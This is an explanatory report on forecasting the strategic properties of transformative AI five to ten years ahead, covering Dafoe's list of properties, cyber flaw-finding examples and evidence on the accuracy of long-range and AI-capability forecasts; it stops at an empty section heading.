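# Forecasting the strategic properties of transformative AI five to ten years ahead

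## What are the strategic properties of transformative AI, and what would it mean to forecast them?

Strategic forecasting of AI means predicting AI's strategic properties, which are the features that change how states, companies and other groups compete or cooperate. People often confuse this with forecasting capabilities, meaning what a system can do under test. For example, "By 2031 an AI will find software flaws better than any human" is a forecast about a capability, while "This will favour defenders" is a forecast about a strategic property. A forecaster could predict the date of the capability correctly and still be wrong about whether it helps attackers or defenders more.

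Defence ministries and banks planning for the 2030s mostly want the strategic answer. Most forecasting methods aim at the capability, as Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues (2026) found in *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, a review of the field for the American policy research organisation RAND. (Language models drafted most of the review's text, which the human researchers then checked and revised.)

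### What counts as transformative AI

Dafoe (2018), in *AI Governance*, a research agenda from Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, defined transformative AI as advanced AI that could lead to "radical changes in welfare, wealth, or power". Other writers had used "transformative" for anything from the reorganisation of an industry to a transition as large as the agricultural or industrial revolution. Dafoe deliberately chose a middle scale and used a separate term, "revolutionary impacts", for the largest changes. Researchers who attend only to revolutions may miss how one begins, because the first domesticated plants and the first steam engines would not have looked revolutionary to most people who saw them. Dafoe acknowledged that a broad definition can also draw attention away from the biggest effects.

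Many forecasters keep the narrower meaning. Sarma and colleagues trace it to a 2016 essay by Holden Karnofsky, then at the grant-maker Open Philanthropy, and note that modellers often define it by something measurable, such as a tenfold acceleration in economic growth. Transformative AI in Dafoe's sense should therefore arrive earlier than in Karnofsky's, and two forecasters can seem to disagree when they have only defined the term differently.

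Dafoe's definition doesn't require general intelligence. A system that was superhuman at cybersecurity and useless at everything else could qualify. A large enough fall in the cost of something AI already does could also qualify.

### The properties on Dafoe's list

Dafoe posed the strategic properties as questions, with few worked cases. Cybersecurity has since supplied several.

The best known is the *offence–defence balance*, the relative cost of attacking and of defending against attack. Dafoe calls a technology defence-biased if, for a given goal, attacking costs relatively more than defending, and offence-biased in the opposite case. The concept comes from military studies, and *Uplifted Attackers, Human Defenders* (2025) credits Glaser and Kaufmann with an early formal version in 1998. AI that finds software flaws could tip the balance either way, since attackers can exploit the flaws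 and the software's owners can repair them. The US National Academies, in *Implications of AI for Cybersecurity* (2026), expect attackers to gain in the near term and defenders perhaps later, while the political scientist Lennart Maschmeyer, in *The AI Revolution in Cyber Conflict* (2026), expects the defence to gain more. The bias also depends on the attacker's goal. Maschmeyer thinks that large, well-defended organisations will become harder to break into and small, poor ones easier, so the same technology can be defence-biased when the target is a central bank and offence-biased when it is a village clinic.

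A technology is *destruction-biased* if it makes value easy to destroy but perhaps hard to capture. For example, an AI system might help a small group design a pandemic virus. The group could kill millions of people but would gain nothing it could hold, tax or sell. An invader usually limits the damage somewhat because it wants the territory more or less intact, but this group would have no such reason for restraint.

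*First-mover advantages* give actors an economic or military reason to develop and deploy a capability quickly. Dafoe notes that the advantage can go to whoever attacks first or to whoever develops the capability first. Software flaws show this pressure on a small scale, because when two parties can find the same flaw, the first to find it has a good chance of deciding whether it is repaired or exploited. In November 2026 Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, announced that it would give software makers 30 days instead of 90 to repair a serious flaw before it published the details, starting with reports made in January 2027. It did so partly because a flaw that one model can find is increasingly likely to be found by another, as Infosecurity Magazine reported in *Anthropic Cuts Disclosure Deadline to 30 Days For Serious Bugs*.

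The most extreme case is *decisive strategic advantage*, which Dafoe, borrowing the term from the philosopher Nick Bostrom, defines as an advantage sufficient to "achieve complete world domination". Dafoe thinks first-mover advantages and offence bias may make it more likely. No real example exists, but a state would have such an advantage if its AI could disable every rival's nuclear forces in a single cyber strike, before any of them could retaliate. The United States did not come to dominate the world even though it was the only nuclear power from 1945 to 1949, which suggests how large the advantage would have to be.

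Technologies can also be *centralising* or *decentralising*, and AI that finds software flaws has been both within a year. In April 2026 Anthropic gave a powerful flaw-finding model, Claude Mythos Preview, to about 50 partner organisations. *Project Glasswing* (2026) explains that Anthropic withheld the model from the public because no company yet had safeguards strong enough to prevent misuse. By November a reporter with no coding experience had used two free AI models to find a critical flaw in a WordPress plug-in that more than 40,000 sites use. The search took six hours, as Otto (2026) recounted in *I've never hunted for a software vulnerability before*. RAND's *AI agents put offensive cyber within reach of novices* describes a more systematic test, in which publicly available models solved each of a set of hacking exercises in under an hour, for less than $20 in all. Which tendency prevails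 depends on how far the best models stay ahead of the free ones and how long their owners hold them back, and both depend on companies and prices as much as on the technology.

Dafoe also asks whether AI will favour *autocracy or democracy*. Lie detection, social manipulation, autonomous weapons and sensors everywhere could shift control from publics to leaders. AI could also give citizens new ways to make decisions and hold governments to account. Maschmeyer expects AI to make cyber conflict between states milder but to greatly strengthen authoritarian repression.

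Whether rivals can strike agreements about AI depends a good deal on its *transparency*, meaning how much outsiders can observe. Satellites can't photograph a trained model's capabilities as they can a missile silo. Outsiders can sometimes estimate how much computing went into training the model, but Sarma and colleagues call this a crude measure, because the same amount of computing can yield different capabilities.

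*Dual-use* technology makes the problem harder because outsiders struggle to tell a dangerous or military system from a safe or commercial one. Mythos Preview is a clear example. Anthropic used it to search open-source software for flaws so that the maintainers could fix them. In wolfSSL, a security library that billions of devices use, the model found a flaw and built a working attack that would let a criminal set up a fake bank website with a valid-looking certificate.

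Finally, AI could *enhance cooperation* by advising, mediating disputes or pointing out bargains that strangers had missed. Cheap AI surveillance might check whether parties were keeping an agreement, while cryptography hid their other secrets from the inspectors. Dafoe also imagines contracts that an AI adjudicates, with heavy penalties written into the code, which could let parties make promises they cannot go back on. Such contracts might be most valuable to great powers, which have no strong court above them to enforce their agreements.

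Later writers have used a broader category. *Advanced AI Governance*, a literature review, uses "strategic parameters" for any feature of the world that largely determines what the governance problem looks like, including how fast AI develops, who builds it and which policies apply. Those are mostly conditions under which AI arrives, whereas a strategic property is supposed to belong to the technology. The distinction is blurry, though, since Mythos Preview, for example, centralised power because of who held it.

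Dafoe asks whether the character, timing and order of developments will be foreseeable, a question that bears on all his others. History gives some grounds for doubt. In 1901, two years before the Wright brothers built their first aeroplane, Wilbur Wright told his brother "that men would not fly for fifty years". Penicillin took about ten years from its discovery to a demonstration that convinced a major funder. The order of events may be the hardest part to predict. If AI improved suddenly across many tasks, most of the important capabilities would arrive together, and Dafoe points out that work on their likely sequence would then have been largely wasted.

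### Capability, deployment, transformation

Sarma and colleagues separate three events that forecasters tend to merge. A *capability* exists once some system, probably inside the company that developed it, can do a given task. *Deployment* comes when widely used products or workflows include that capability. *Societal transformation* begins when the capability measurably affects productivity, jobs, national security or geopolitics on a significant scale. Computer scientists typically forecast capability, and economists typically forecast transformation. So a researcher who predicts artificial general intelligence (roughly, AI that can do most economically valuable work as well as people can) by 2030 and an economist who predicts no major effect on labour until 2045 may both be right.

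The gaps between stages can be long. American factories adopted electricity two to four decades before the productivity gains showed up across manufacturing. Software can spread much faster. ChatGPT had 100 million users within two months of its launch. Sarma and colleagues add that sufficiently capable AI might help speed up its own deployment, and warn against assuming that the old lags will hold.

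Project Glasswing, Anthropic's scheme with the 50 partners, shows how a forecast can be right about one stage and wrong about the next. Suppose someone in 2021 had predicted that by 2026 an AI would find thousands of serious flaws in critical software, and that most of them would be fixed within months. They would have been right about the capability, since Anthropic and its partners found more than ten thousand flaws of high or critical severity in the first month or so. Anthropic chose to keep deployment narrow. Repair lagged much further behind. By late May, maintainers of open-source software had patched 75 of the 530 high- or critical-severity flaws that Anthropic had reported to them. In November, *Anthropic's Glasswing Finds Many Security Flaws Yet Delivers Few Fixes* (Poireault, 2026) reported that Patrick Garrity of the security firm VulnCheck could find only 217 fixes after seven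 months.

Garrity's figure probably undercounts total repairs. Some patches come out without a public notice, and Mozilla alone had fixed 271 flaws in one version of Firefox while testing the model. But Anthropic agrees that patching is slower than discovery. It describes repair as the new bottleneck, and the gap between the two as a risk in its own right.

Strategic effects need not follow the stages in order. As Sarma and colleagues observe, a dangerous capability can have consequences before anyone deploys it widely. A single intelligence agency with one unreleased model might change what its rivals can keep secret. An effect on democracy would probably take much longer to show, because large numbers of people would first have to live with the technology.

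### Why five to ten years

The forecast window is the time between making a forecast and the date it concerns. Large public commitments take roughly five to ten years to produce results, and some take longer. The most expensive American weapons programmes now take over 12 years on average to deliver a capability, according to the US Government Accountability Office's yearly audit, *Weapon Systems Annual Assessment* (2026), and the office expects that average to rise. The Pentagon also has a fast route with a target of five years. Of 40 programmes that took it between 2018 and 2025, 18 started with immature technology.

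Power plants, which data centres depend on, are not much quicker to bring online. US projects that began operating in the first half of 2026 had joined the queue for a grid connection a median of 4.8 years earlier, according to Interconnection.fyi's *Queues Are Healing* (2026). Laws and alliances can take similarly long. The European Commission proposed the EU's AI Act in April 2021, and under the Act as passed in 2024, most of its duties would begin in August 2026. Australia, Britain and the United States announced their AUKUS submarine pact in 2021, and Australia is due to get its first submarine in the early 2030s.

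Whoever approves such a project is betting on how AI will have changed warfare, electricity demand or politics by the time the project is ready. A defence ministry that started work on an average major weapon today would receive it around 2038. Yet most scored forecasts cover a year or less, so evidence that forecasters are accurate is weakest at the longer horizons where decisions most need forecasts.

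### How to tell a good forecast from a bad one

A probability forecast uses a number, such as 70%, instead of a word like "likely". People can learn from it only if they can later agree on whether the event happened. *Resolution* means settling a forecasting question by an observed outcome, under rules the organisers fix in advance.

Even forecasts about capabilities can be hard to score. In June 2025 an AI called Xbow reached the top of the leaderboard at HackerOne, a website that ranks hackers by the flaws they submit. If topping HackerOne counts as beating every human hacker, the forecast that an AI would do so by 2031 had already come true. A stricter rule would have left the question open. Maschmeyer points out that many of Xbow's nearly 1,000 submissions were fairly basic flaws, the sort that automation finds in bulk, and that humans still seemed better at finding the most prized ones.

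Forecasts about strategic questions are even harder to score. Dafoe records a conjecture by Eric Schmidt, the former chief executive of Google, that AI would favour the defence in cyberspace. It had no date or measure, so nobody can judge whether it was right. Good measures are hard to find, and the National Academies report that there is no widely accepted framework even for evaluating AI's cyber capabilities. One candidate is the share of discovered flaws that hackers go on to exploit. *Fears of an AI cyber apocalypse are a bit premature*, a Times Leader editorial, cites a Google estimate of about 0.2% as a sign that defenders are ahead for now. But monthly disclosures of flaws roughly doubled over the half-year the estimate covers, which would cut the share by about half even if attackers exploited as many flaws as before.

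Once a question has resolved, the *Brier score* gives the size of the error. It is the squared gap between the probability and the outcome, where the outcome counts as 1 if the event happened and 0 if it did not. For a forecast of 90%:

- the event happens: (0.9 − 1)² = 0.01
- the event does not happen: (0.9 − 0)² = 0.81

Scorers average this over all of a forecaster's questions, and lower is better. A perfect record scores 0, and someone who says 50% every time scores 0.25. Squaring penalizes confident mistakes heavily. A forecaster who says 90% on a run of questions of which only 60% come true will average 0.6 × 0.01 + 0.4 × 0.81 = 0.33, which is worse than saying 50% throughout. Forecasters also can't improve their expected score by exaggerating. If a forecaster believes the probability is *q* but reports *p*, the expected score is *q*(1 − *p*)² + (1 − *q*)*p*², which is lowest when *p*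 equals *q*.

*Calibration* is how closely stated probabilities match how often the events happen. When a well-calibrated forecaster gives events a 70% chance, about 70% of them occur. Calibration is valuable but limited. Someone who gives 10% to each of a hundred questions, ten of which come true, has perfect calibration and a Brier score of 0.09, but these forecasts don't help anyone tell which ten will come true. Measuring calibration also requires many resolved questions. Someone who starts making ten-year forecasts today will see the first results in 2036, and Sarma and colleagues count the lack of resolved forecasts among the main weaknesses of AI forecasting.

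A *base rate* is how often similar events have happened, and forecasters use it as a starting point. According to the American Public Power Association, 13% of the generating capacity for which developers sought a US grid connection between 2000 and 2020 was running by the end of 2025. Someone guessing whether a newly proposed plant will ever operate could reasonably start near 13% and adjust for the details of that plant. There is no such record for transformative AI. Electrification, nuclear weapons and the internet are all arguable comparisons, but they suggest different answers.

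*Superforecasters*, people with a record of high accuracy in forecasting tournaments, habitually start from base rates. The name comes from the work of the psychologist Philip Tetlock, whose team competed in a tournament that a US intelligence research agency ran from 2011 to 2015 and picked out roughly the top 2% of its volunteers each year. Tetlock found that pooled forecasts from skilled generalists can match or beat those of domain experts when the questions are well specified. The questions he studied were mostly about geopolitics and mostly resolved within about a year. Sarma and colleagues caution that good calibration on short-term questions does not guarantee accuracy about unprecedented transformative events.

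## How well can anyone forecast five to ten years ahead?

People often make forecasts five to ten years ahead, but researchers have rarely checked them. *How Feasible Is Long-range Forecasting?* (Muehlhauser 2019), a review for the grant-maker Open Philanthropy, found no study without serious flaws that had scored a large and varied set of forecasts ten or more years out. The available evidence includes a large study of experts that mostly stopped at five years, some tournaments whose questions closed within months, one small study that ran for 25 years, and several collections of old technology forecasts.

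### Experts against simple rules

The large study is Tetlock's *Expert Political Judgment* (2005). Beginning in the 1980s, he asked 284 political and economic specialists for roughly 28,000 forecasts, some inside their own field and some outside it. Typical questions were whether a country's growth would speed up, slow down or stay about the same over five years, and whether the majority party in a stable democracy would still hold its majority two elections later. Each question had a fixed set of answers, so Tetlock could compare the specialists with random guessing and with simple rules, such as always forecasting the base rate.

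Specialists struggled to beat people from other fields and had trouble beating base rates on changes of leader, changes of policy and economic indicators, according to a later summary in *Long-Range Subjective-Probability Forecasts of Slow-Motion Variables in World Politics* (Tetlock, Karvetski and colleagues, 2023). Some reviewers concluded that experts were no better than chimpanzees throwing darts, but Tetlock and his co-authors say the study did not show this.

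Accuracy also fell the further ahead people forecast. Tetlock wrote in a 2015 book that it had "declined toward chance five years out", and people often quote the line as proof that longer forecasts are worthless. When Muehlhauser checked the scores, he found a smaller drop than the claim had led him to expect. The study could not show how accurate ten-year forecasts are. Its "long-term" forecasts usually covered three to five years, because only a few of the ten-year questions had come due by 2005.

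### Superforecasters and their short windows

The tournament that produced the superforecasters was much larger, with more than 25,000 forecasters and well over a million predictions, according to *Superforecasting* (Schoemaker and Tetlock, 2016). *The Psychology of Intelligence Analysis* (Mellers, Stone and colleagues, 2015) analysed a core group of 743 people who made over 150,000 forecasts on 199 events in two years. After the first year, Tetlock's team, the Good Judgment Project, put its 60 best forecasters into elite teams. *Identifying and Cultivating Superforecasters as a Method of Improving Probabilistic Predictions* (Mellers and colleagues, 2015) found that these 60 stayed highly accurate for two more years. If they had simply been lucky, they should have slipped back towards the average.

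Mellers and her co-authors also found that superforecasters predicting 300 days ahead could tell which events would happen and which would not as reliably as regular forecasters predicting 60 days ahead. That is a large advantage, but 300 days is only ten months, and most of the tournament's questions had windows of one to six months.

An unpublished chart from the project's fourth year covers slightly longer forecasts. It measures accuracy by AUC, which is how often a forecaster gives a higher probability to an event that happened than to one that did not, so 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. About 375 days before questions closed, regular forecasters were roughly at chance, while superforecasters were well above it and about as accurate as they were at 125 days. Muehlhauser considers this compatible with a slow decline over longer periods, but stresses that nobody can know. A ten-year forecast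 is almost ten times as long as any in the chart.

Newer contests don't yet show how well anyone can forecast five to ten years ahead. The Metaculus Cup, which an AI system won in September 2026, has a four-month forecasting window, according to the Hindustan Times. Some superforecasters answered questions with much longer windows in the XPT, a 2022 tournament on existential risk, but most of those questions are still open.

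### Nuclear weapons and borders over 25 years

Tetlock also asked small groups some 10- and 25-year questions, with 13 people in 1988 and 34 in 1997, and by 2022 he could score their answers. They gave the probability that each of 21 countries or groups would openly declare itself a nuclear power, backed by a test explosion, within 5, 10 and 25 years. The 1997 group also judged 40 possible secessions and border changes. Tetlock and his co-authors counted people as experts if they had worked professionally on the subject.

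They compared the forecasters with two rules, one of which always predicted no change. The other gave every case a probability of change equal to the actual frequency of change in that period, which nobody could have known in advance. The table gives the Brier scores, where lower is better.

| Subject and window | Predict no change | True base rate | Non-experts | Experts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nuclear weapons, 5 years | 0.02 | 0.02 | 0.03 | 0.02 |
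| Nuclear weapons, 10 years | 0.10 | 0.09 | 0.06 | 0.03 |
| Nuclear weapons, 25 years | 0.12 | 0.10 | 0.08 | 0.05 |
| Borders, 5 years | 0.10 | 0.09 | 0.06 | 0.06 |
| Borders, 10 years | 0.13 | 0.11 | 0.07 | 0.07 |
| Borders, 25 years | 0.23 | 0.17 | 0.15 | 0.15 |

At ten years, the nuclear experts did very well. On average, they gave a probability of 62% to declarations that happened and 4% to those that did not, while non-experts gave 44% and 6%. At five years, the experts only tied with the rule that nothing would change. On borders, experts and non-experts did equally well at every time horizon, and both groups beat both rules.

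Tetlock and his co-authors suspect that the science behind nuclear weapons is better developed than the science of why borders change. *Prediction in international relations is hard sometimes*, a published commentary, offers a similar explanation, that proliferation is a technical subject and puts outsiders at a disadvantage.

This is the best available evidence for forecasting skill at ten years, and it is thin. The nuclear results depend on three countries: India and Pakistan, which tested weapons in 1998, and North Korea, which did so in 2006. A forecaster who worried about those three and dismissed everyone else would have scored very well. Tetlock's team deliberately chose things that seldom change, to give forecasters a reasonable chance of success, and acknowledges that the questions were easy and the period calm. A follow-up paper, *Exploring the limits on Meliorism*, reports an AUC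 of 0.97 for specialists and 0.89 for generalists on the 25-year nuclear questions. It attributes scores that high to some mix of easy questions and unusually gifted forecasters.

The scores also depend on what happened to occur. In 1997 the nuclear experts gave a 5% chance, on average, that someone would use a nuclear weapon in combat within ten years. The non-experts said 13%. No one did, so the experts scored better. If someone had, the experts would have scored worse with the same forecasts, at 0.85 against the non-experts' 0.73. We can't tell from one run of history whether the experts were right about the risk or the world was lucky.

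Many of the forecasters also raised their probabilities too little as the window grew. If an event has probability *f* in one period and the risk stays constant, its probability over *T* periods is 1 − (1 − *f*)^*T*. So a 20% chance over five years implies 1 − 0.8² = 36% over ten years and 1 − 0.8⁵ = 67% over 25. Forecasters whose first estimate was 10% or more mostly gave lower probabilities for longer windows than the formula does, perhaps because they stayed too close to that estimate. The nuclear experts came closest to the formula's results. The formula is wrong if the risk changes over time, but it can serve as a check when extending a five-year forecast to ten.

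### Scoring old technology forecasts

A quicker way to study long-range forecasting is to check old forecasts against what happened. Muehlhauser tried this and mostly gave up. One forecast from 1964 was that "reliable weather forecasts" would be in use between 1972 and 1988, but it didn't define "reliable". Another from the same year was for a central data store with "wide access", which could have come true in different decades depending on whether "wide" means thousands of users or billions. Even precise forecasts can be hard to check. To score a 1967 prediction of the number of Americans aged 14 and over in 2000, researchers found two sources that disagreed substantially, one of which counted only people aged 15 and over.

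Few of the old forecasters stated probabilities, so nobody can measure their calibration. Without a simple rule to compare their forecasts with, nobody can tell whether they were skilled or had picked easy questions. As far as Muehlhauser could find, nobody connected with the most prominent long-range studies went back to check the forecasts.

The most favourable result comes from *Long-Term Forecasts of Military Technologies for a 20–30 Year Horizon* (Kott and Perconti, 2018). Kott and Perconti, who both worked at the US Army's research laboratory, took 81 statements about ground-warfare technology in 2020 made by five writers in the 1990s, one of whom had written a novel. Ten senior Army technologists rated the statements in their own fields from 0 (not true at all) to 1 (entirely true), so each statement had between four and ten raters. A technology counted as real if any developed country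 had built and tested a working system, put one on sale or used one even experimentally. The average rating was 0.76. Statements about sensing, cyber and command systems averaged 0.87, and those about weapons, armour and vehicles averaged 0.65.

The 0.76 probably overstates the forecasters' accuracy. Kott and Perconti left out texts that were too vague to score. They also changed statements that something was possible if research went well into flat predictions, which could as easily have lowered a cautious author's score as raised it. The raters knew which technologies existed, so when they had to guess what a loosely worded sentence from 1996 meant, they could easily have read it as describing something they had seen. They were also rating forecasts about 2020 roughly two years before that date.

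The list even contains contradictory forecasts. One author predicted electromagnetic guns on aircraft and another predicted none on aircraft or ground vehicles, so at least one miss was certain and one hit was very likely. Kott and Perconti also did not count important technologies that all five authors had failed to mention. They call this perhaps the study's most profound limitation, since a country can be surprised just as badly by a weapon it never thought of. Their later summary for NATO, *How accurate is forecasting of military technologies?* (2025), gives the accuracy as "76% or better". The higher figures come from looser tests, such as whether a forecast had pointed to a promising line of research.

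Other collections give very different numbers, partly because they were scored by different rules. Fye and colleagues, whose 2013 study Kott and Perconti summarise, counted a forecast as right only if its timing was off by at most 30% of the predicted wait, so a ten-year forecast had to come true between years 7 and 13. By that rule, 38 to 39% of forecasts up to ten years ahead succeeded, and 14% of those 11 or more years ahead. Fye and colleagues would count a technology that arrived far too early as a miss, while Kott and Perconti would count it as a hit. The looser rule suits someone deciding whether to build a defence by 2035, who may need to know only that a threat will exist by then, but someone deciding what to buy first needs to know when the threat will arrive.

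The TechCast project, which forecasts when technologies will reach 30% adoption in industrial countries, reported average errors of +3/−1 years at a ten-year distance. Experts apparently judged whether adoption had reached that level. In a much smaller test, a 1981 panel made 18 predictions about mental health care in 2011 and got 13 right; someone guessing by coin flip would get at least that many right about one time in twenty.

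People also tend to preserve and reprint striking forecasts, which can skew any search through old ones. Newspapers in 2014 celebrated Isaac Asimov's 1964 predictions for their accuracy, but Kott and Perconti knew of no one who had scored the whole set. Sceptics about forecasting likewise choose their examples from the famous failures.

### Why forecasters learn so slowly

Mellers, Tetlock and colleagues give five reasons their team won the tournament: it spotted talent, trained people in probability, put them in teams, grouped the best together and combined their forecasts well. Spotting talent took only a year because most questions closed within a few months. To find the best ten-year forecasters this way, organisers would have to wait ten years for a ranking and another ten to learn whether the winners had been lucky.

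Forecasters also have to wait years to learn from long-range forecasts. Someone in the tournament could learn from about a hundred results a year, but someone who waits for the outcomes of one batch of ten-year forecasts before making the next gets about four rounds in a 40-year career. Larger batches help less than their size suggests, because all the questions in a batch cover the same decade, and a single war or financial crisis can upset dozens of forecasts at once.

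Habits that improve short-term forecasts may make long-term ones worse. In *Hurdles of using forecasting as a tool for making sense of AI*, Sempere gives the example of "things will change more slowly than you think", which is usually sound advice for the next three months but may be bad advice for the next ten years. A forecaster who has absorbed this rule from hundreds of short-term questions might not notice that they are relying on it.

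Sempere also points out that predicting no change works well until a sudden change happens. Suppose the true chance of a worldwide catastrophe is 2% each year, and one forecaster says 2% every year while another says 0%. In a quiet year, the forecaster who says 0% gets a perfect Brier score of 0 and the other gets 0.0004. The chance of ten quiet years in a row is 0.98¹⁰, or about 82%, so the forecaster who ignored the danger ends up with the better record in roughly four decades out of five. Tetlock and his co-authors suggest a logarithmic score for such cases, because it penalizes forecasters far more for giving a tiny probability to something that then happens. But in a quiet decade, the forecaster who said 0% still gets the better score.

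### What stays predictable

Some quantities are easier to forecast because they change slowly, with little added or removed each year compared with the total. Most of the people alive in 2000 had already been born in 1980, and a 1980 forecast put the world's population in 2000 at 6.35 billion, close to the actual figure of about 6.1 billion. Carbon dioxide stays in the air for a long time, and a 1972 forecast of 380 parts per million for 2000 was close to the actual figure of about 370.

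Forecasts can also stay accurate over long periods when they rest on steady technical trends. Albright reviewed predictions made in 1967 for the year 2000 and judged about 80% of those on computers and communications correct, but less than half of those in every other field. He suggested that computing was already visibly getting cheaper and more powerful in 1967, so forecasters only had to assume that this would continue. Kott, writing on the defence website War on the Rocks, points to weapons whose performance has grown fairly regularly for 700 years. Kott and Perconti's higher scores for information technology fit the same pattern, though they say the reasons are far from obvious.

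Borders and nuclear status are predictable in a weaker sense. They seldom change, so a forecast of "no change" is usually right, and the skill is in predicting the exceptions. Forecasters have much less information to use when the outcome depends on a close contest or a few people's decisions, as with the majority party two elections from now, a turn in the economy or the next leader. The date of an invention is also hard to predict, even when forecasters can foresee the invention itself.

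A strategic forecast usually needs both kinds of prediction. A planner in 1997 might have extended a trend and foreseen cheap, precise sensors by 2020. To say which countries would gain from them, the planner would also have had to predict who would buy them, how rivals would respond and whether anyone would go to war. Kott and Perconti did not score the forecasters' claims about strategy, so their 76% figure covers only capabilities.

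## How accurate have forecasts of AI capabilities been?

Most scored forecasts made since 2022 have underestimated how fast AI capabilities would improve. Forecasters have also sometimes overestimated progress, mainly on coding tests and in how soon AI agents (systems that carry out long tasks on their own) would work alongside people. Nearly all the scored forecasts were made one to four years ahead.

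### What AI researchers expected

In 2016 Katja Grace, who leads the research project AI Impacts, surveyed AI researchers who had published at leading conferences, and 352 responded. They estimated the year by which AI would have a 50% chance of reaching each of 32 milestones, from folding laundry to writing a school history essay.

In June 2023 the writer Scott Alexander, in *Through a Glass Darkly*, compared the answers with what had happened and judged them "just right". By his count the researchers had been too optimistic about six milestones and too pessimistic about six. They had correctly picked 2023 for the history essay. For each milestone they had also given a range of years they were 90% sure of, and Alexander found only one clear miss, because AI still could not beat the best humans at the video game Angry Birds.

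That verdict came too early to include the largest errors. The researchers had predicted that AI would prove theorems good enough for the top mathematics journals in 2066, and in 2023 nobody could yet show that they were wrong. By October 2026 AI had solved hundreds of important open problems in mathematics, according to Benjamin Todd's scorecard, *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* (2026), so the prediction was about 40 years too late. The accurate dates may also have been less precise than they look, because people tend to say "about ten years" when they don't know. The researchers gave 2026, exactly ten years after the survey, for 15 of the 32 milestones, including all six that AI reached early.

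Grace repeated the survey in the summer of 2022, with the same wording and mostly different people. By the time Alexander wrote, AI had reached nine milestones earlier than the new panel expected. None could have been late, since the panel's earliest date was 2024. More damaging, eight of the nine arrived before the panel gave them even a 10% chance. A few had already happened when the researchers answered. For example, a poker program had beaten top professionals in 2019, but the panel expected that in 2027. Alexander's judges decided that ChatGPT, which came out about three months after the survey closed, reached five milestones that the panel had placed four to ten years away.

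The panel did little better at predicting the order in which AI would reach the milestones. Alexander found a correlation of only 0.1 to 0.2 between the predicted and actual orders, where 0 would mean no relation. A planner would have learned almost nothing from the panel's ranking about which capability to prepare for first.

Grace also asked when unaided machines will be able to do every task better and more cheaply than human workers, which she calls high-level machine intelligence. The 2016 group gave it even odds by 2061, and the 2022 group by 2060. In *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues reported that the 2,778 researchers who answered in October 2023 gave it even odds by 2047, 13 years earlier than the 738 who had answered the year before. ChatGPT came out between the two surveys. Yet the dates for the 32 narrower milestones moved earlier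 by only one year on average.

AI Impacts surveyed a fourth group in December 2024 and published the results in September 2026 as *Advanced AI according to 1,580 researchers*. The forecast date had moved again, to 2042, as the Hungarian news site Portfolio reported in *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026). About 10% of those invited replied. Researchers at the leading AI companies were probably underrepresented, because those companies now publish less at the conferences AI Impacts uses to decide whom to invite.

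Nobody can score these dates yet, but all three revisions moved them earlier, which suggests that the first dates were too late. If forecasters had already taken account of everything they could have known, later revisions should be about as likely to go one way as the other. Three revisions are not many, though, and an older poll had already produced dates close to the latest ones. *Future Progress in Artificial Intelligence* (Müller and Bostrom, 2016) reported a median of around 2040 to 2050 from experts polled in 2012 and 2013, although they were a different group answering a differently worded question. Wording can greatly change the result. When AI Impacts asked in 2024 about automating all occupations instead of all tasks, the median was 2098.

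The largest miss was in mathematics. In the 2023 survey, researchers thought AI was 27 years from solving a long-standing problem such as a Millennium Prize problem, one of seven famous questions that each carry a million-dollar prize, as reported in VentureBeat's *Survey says there's a 50% chance AI beats humans at all tasks*. That put the date at 2050, and the median in the December 2024 survey was later still, at about 2054. In September 2026, 21 months after that second survey and about 28 years before its median date, OpenAI published a computer-checked solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, which concerns the equations of fluid flow. Its AI agents had found the proof in 88 hours, as Live Science reported in *Why would you ruin your career?* (2026).

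A median date of 2054 allows some chance of an earlier solution, and one event isn't enough to show that the researchers set that chance too low. But their answers were also hard to reconcile. They expected machines to do every task better than people by 2042, twelve years before they expected machines to solve a problem of this kind.

Some forecasts about the same feat remain unresolved because of their resolution rules. Metaculus' *When will AI solve a Millennium Problem* (2024), a question on a public forecasting website, requires the AI to work independently and a peer-reviewed journal to publish the proof. Its 17 forecasters gave a median date of December 2035.

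### Superforecasters and experts in the XPT

The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament (XPT) let researchers compare superforecasters with domain experts on the same questions. The Forecasting Research Institute ran it with 169 participants between June and October 2022 and rewarded them for accuracy and persuasive arguments. Of the 172 questions, 38 had resolved by mid-2025, including four about AI achievements. The institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk forecasting tournament?* gives the probability that each group had assigned to the actual outcomes of those four.

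| What AI achieved | Superforecasters | Domain experts |
|---|---|---|
| The score reached on MATH, a set of competition problems | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| The score reached on MMLU, exam questions in many subjects | 7.2% | 25% |
| The score reached on QuALITY, a test of reading long texts | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad by July 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |
| Average | 9.7% | 24.6% |

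Both groups did badly, and the superforecasters did worse. On the Olympiad question, the superforecasters' forecast of 2.3% gives a Brier score of 0.95 and the other group's 8.6% gives 0.84, compared with 0.25 for a forecast of 50%.

If the four events had been independent, the superforecasters' probabilities would imply about a 1 in 32,000 chance of all four happening. They clearly were not independent, since the same advances in language models contributed to all of them. If a single cause determined all four, the chance could be as high as 2.3%, the probability of the least likely event. The superforecasters did poorly even on that assumption, but they may have made one large mistake about language models rather than four separate ones.

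The superforecasters and experts also greatly overestimated progress in green hydrogen and in machines that remove carbon dioxide from the air, so they were not simply cautious about new technology. For carbon removal in 2024, the superforecasters' median forecast was 0.32 million tonnes and the experts' was 0.60 million, while the actual figure was 0.01 million.

Over all 38 questions, the two groups were about equally accurate, and both were far more accurate than a sample of educated members of the public. But they did not beat two very simple methods, one that assumed nothing would change and one that extended the current trend. The Forecasting Research Institute thinks the simple methods did well partly because many questions were about rare events that did not occur, or about quantities that change slowly. So the result doesn't show that extending trends would have predicted the AI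 scores.

The median forecast was much more accurate than a typical individual's, by about one standard deviation. It was probably slightly more accurate than assuming no change, but it did not beat extending the trend. Taking the median cancels errors in opposite directions but can't remove an error that most forecasters share, and on AI most of the XPT's forecasters were wrong in the same direction.

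The forecasting site Metaculus has a better record. Alexander reports that the forecaster Vasco Grilo compared the site's forecasts with a simple base-rate formula on 1,373 yes-or-no questions, 56 of them about AI. The site beat the formula on AI questions, but by only about 70% of its margin on questions in general. Alexander notes that the AI questions may just have been harder. Most questions on the site also close within about a year, much sooner than the five to ten years considered here.

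### Forecasts for 2025 and 2026

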